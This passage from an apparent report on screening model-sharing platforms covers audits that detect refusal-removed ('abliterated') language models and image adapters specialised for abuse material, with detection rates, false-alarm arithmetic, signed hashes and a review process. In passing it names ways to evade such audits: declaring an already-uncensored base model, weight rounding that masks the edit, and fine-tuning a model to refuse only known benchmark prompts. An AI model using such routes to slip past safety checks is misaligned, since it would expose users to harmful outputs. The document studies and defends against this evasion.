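| 10% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 100 |
| 1% | 90 | 1,089 | 8% | 10 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a large platform. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". That is about 0.5% of the 1.86 million models that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted in the same year. The search terms included "roleplay", which must have brought in some ordinary models, and the search would have missed models whose makers didn't mention the change.

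A platform doesn't need an audit to find models advertised as uncensored, so the audit is most useful for the rest. The share of uncensored models among them is presumably even lower. If it were 0.1%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

Even if only 8% of the flags are correct, screening can save a lot of work. If 1% of a platform's 10,000 models are uncensored, testing only the 1,179 flagged models would still find 90 of the 100 uncensored ones. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audits public fine-tunes with 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks. Running these prompts on all 10,000 models would take 125 million answers, compared with about 15 million for the flagged models. However, automatically blocking every flagged model would remove about twelve harmless models for each uncensored one.

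The uncertainty in the false alarm rate matters more when uncensored models are rare. If 1% of models were uncensored, 23% of flags would be correct at a false alarm rate of 3%, but only 4% would be correct at a rate of 22%. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be 0.9%. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, an auditor would have to test about 330 harmless checkpoints without a false alarm, whereas Hurtado had 37.

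Hurtado chose the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. This is a reasonable default for comparing methods, but it does not account for how rare uncensored models are or how many models the platform can test.

### Whether the audit beats a short conversation

Most of the registry remained unprocessed for lack of computing power, although Hurtado describes the two signals as requiring little computation. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the auditor has to download and load both it and the base model. Platforms already store the files, so they can skip the download, but they still have to load the models.

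Once the candidate is in memory, computing the refusal gap requires running it on 1,000 prompts. A direct test with 30 answers of up to 256 tokens each would generate at most 7,680 tokens, and would also need a classifier to judge the answers. Hurtado used such a classifier to decide which models counted as uncensored. The direct test may not take much more work than the audit, which only predicts its result.

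There are still reasons to look inside the model. Google points out that somebody could fine-tune a model to refuse prompts from well-known benchmarks but comply with new ones. An audit also avoids producing harmful text. But Hurtado didn't test models trained to pass a behavioural test, so the experiment doesn't show that the audit would catch them.

Rounding a model's weights to compress it can hide an edit when the weights are compared with the base model's. More than half the repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, often with weights rounded to about four bits. Suppose this rounding adds an error with 1% of a matrix's energy. In a model with 4,096 activation coordinates, abliteration removes about 0.024% of the matrix's energy if the refusal direction is typical. The edit would then account for about 2% of the energy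 in the difference from the base model, and E₁ would be very low. Rounding should affect the activation signal much less, since Google reports that rounding weights to four or eight bits changed AMS's separation by less than 5%.

### Trust in the declared base model

Both signals compare the candidate with a base model, which the uploader usually names. If the uploader names the wrong base by mistake, detection may still work. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the pretrained model instead of the instruction-tuned one it came from, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection.

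A dishonest declaration is worse, because if the declared base has also lost its refusals, the candidate looks normal next to it. The audit missed both models that Hurtado tested this way.

The platform therefore has to obtain the base model from its publisher, and can verify it with a signed cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight gives a different string. The publisher computes the hash of the original weights and signs it with a private key that nobody else has. The auditor recomputes the hash from the downloaded file and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the file is the one the publisher signed. Hurtado recommends using signed hashes or hardware that certifies where a model came from, and would reject any base model that only the uploader vouches for.

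A signature doesn't show that the candidate was made from that base, or that the base is safe. To check the candidate's origin, the auditor can see whether the update is implausibly large, because subtracting an unrelated model gives a difference about as large as the weights themselves. To check the base's safety, Hurtado suggests running the refusal audit on it too, but has not tested this. Asking the base model 30 harmful questions would be simpler, and the platform would have to do it only once for all models derived from that base.

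Comparing hashes can also reveal accidental mislabelling. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models' internal representations develop during training, checked that no two checkpoints in a series had the same hash. The check failed for widely copied files of Pythia-2.8B, a public research model. Files labelled as the standard version contained the weights of another version, trained on deduplicated data. A signature alone might not have revealed this, because a publisher can sign a mislabelled file.

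Even when the base model is authentic, an owner can optimise a model against the audit so that it evades both signals and still complies with harmful requests.

### When nobody may generate the outputs

The law forbids generating child sexual abuse material even for testing, so the platform can't check a flagged adapter by prompting it for such material. The ban also restricts how the screening method can be designed. Suriyakumar and colleagues rejected an existing method because it needs example images of the target content. They also avoided optimising the inputs to make harmful adapters stand out, because the optimised inputs might generate the material, and a court might see that as intent.

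The auditor runs the adapted diffusion model on random noise, which is an ordinary input because diffusion models turn noise into an image over many small steps. The auditor runs the model for 30 steps, records activations from selected layers, and averages them over the steps and noise samples. A linear classifier, trained on adapters with known labels, then predicts the adapter's category from these averages.

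The most important test used adapters from outside the laboratory. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected about 1,000 harmless and adult-content adapters from CivitAI, a platform for sharing image models. Authorised organisations gave them access to adapters specialised for abuse material, but the researchers never handled the material itself.

| Image model | Abuse-specialised adapters | Correctly identified | Harmless adapters misclassified as abuse-specialised |
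|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | all | under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | all | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | all | 4.2% |

The classifier also put 2% to 4% of the adult-content adapters in the abuse category. Some of these classifications may be correct, because nobody knows exactly what was in the adapters' training data.

Identifying every abuse-specialised adapter is impressive, but 18 out of 18 is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 85%, and 74 out of 74 with 96%. Adapters from the same maker may also resemble each other, which would make the evidence weaker than the sample sizes alone would imply. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the categories are separable and do not claim near-perfect detection in use.

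A related experiment shows why the researchers prefer activations to raw weights. Among adapters from CivitAI for Stable Diffusion XL, the adult-content ones had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the harmless ones, and their makers typically used a higher learning rate. A classifier given only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one given compressed weights. When the researchers rescaled every layer's update to the same size, the AUROC of the weight classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of the activation classifier rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943. This shows that the weight classifier depended on update size. The researchers also say that the rescaling preserves what the adapter does, which seems doubtful because scaling an update changes how strongly it acts.

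Rarity is a bigger problem here than for abliteration. If a platform received 200,000 adapters a month and one in 10,000 were specialised for abuse material, a detector that caught all 20 of these with a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 2,000 others. Without generating images, reviewers would have to rely on the adapter's description, the uploader's history and help from authorised organisations. Deleting a flagged adapter on the score alone would nearly always be a mistake, but holding it back until someone has reviewed it may be acceptable.

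### From a flag to a decision

Where testing is lawful, a platform could screen language models in four steps.

1. Obtain the base model from its publisher, verify its signed hash, and check that the size of the update is plausible. If this fails, go straight to step 3.
2. Compute the refusal gap and the top share, and compare them with those of harmless fine-tunes of the same base. Flag as many of the highest-scoring models as the platform can test.
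3. Ask each flagged model a few dozen harmful questions and grade the complete answers.
4. Run a full evaluation on the models that comply, then decide whether to publish, block or repair them.

Hurtado likewise recommends reviewing a flagged model manually rather than rejecting it. One reason is that a correctly identified edit may have barely changed the model's behaviour. In Han and Takahashi's audit, a model labelled "abliterated" scored only 1.9 points below the official instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on safety. A coding fine-tune lost 3.1 points, and one whose name indicates function calling lost 5.7.

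In the pilot reported in CTC Sentinel, 15% of answers began with a refusal or warning and then gave the requested content anyway. If the short test reads only the first 20 tokens, it will miss these answers. Compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, so the platform should ask each question with different stated purposes. It should also ask the base model the same questions for comparison.

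Evaluators should use the answers from the short test, rather than the scores, to choose which flagged models receive the full evaluation. TRACE's correlation with attack success came mostly from differences between training objectives, and nobody has shown that Hurtado's score ranks uncensored models by how much harm they would do.

Repairing a model may be an alternative to blocking it. Han and Takahashi extract a safety direction from the base model and add it to a fine-tune as a small adapter, without further training. They tested this on the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B and seven of its derivatives. On average, these eight models scored 4.9 points below the official instruction-tuned version on safety, and the adapter raised their scores by 8.5 points. Anyone who downloads the model can remove the adapter, so the method suits a company that runs the model itself better than a platform that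 distributes the weights.

A pass in step 2 means only that the model shows no clear sign of this kind of edit. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, refusals weakened by accident, or an uncensored model like DarkIdol, so a company should test a model's behaviour before deploying it, even if it passes. A platform can't test every model this way, and random checks would be slow to find the ones that screening missed. If 1% of the screened models were uncensored, only about ten of the 8,821 that pass would be, and a random sample of 300 would have a 29% chance of including at least one. The platform would protect more people with the same effort by testing the most downloaded models that pass.
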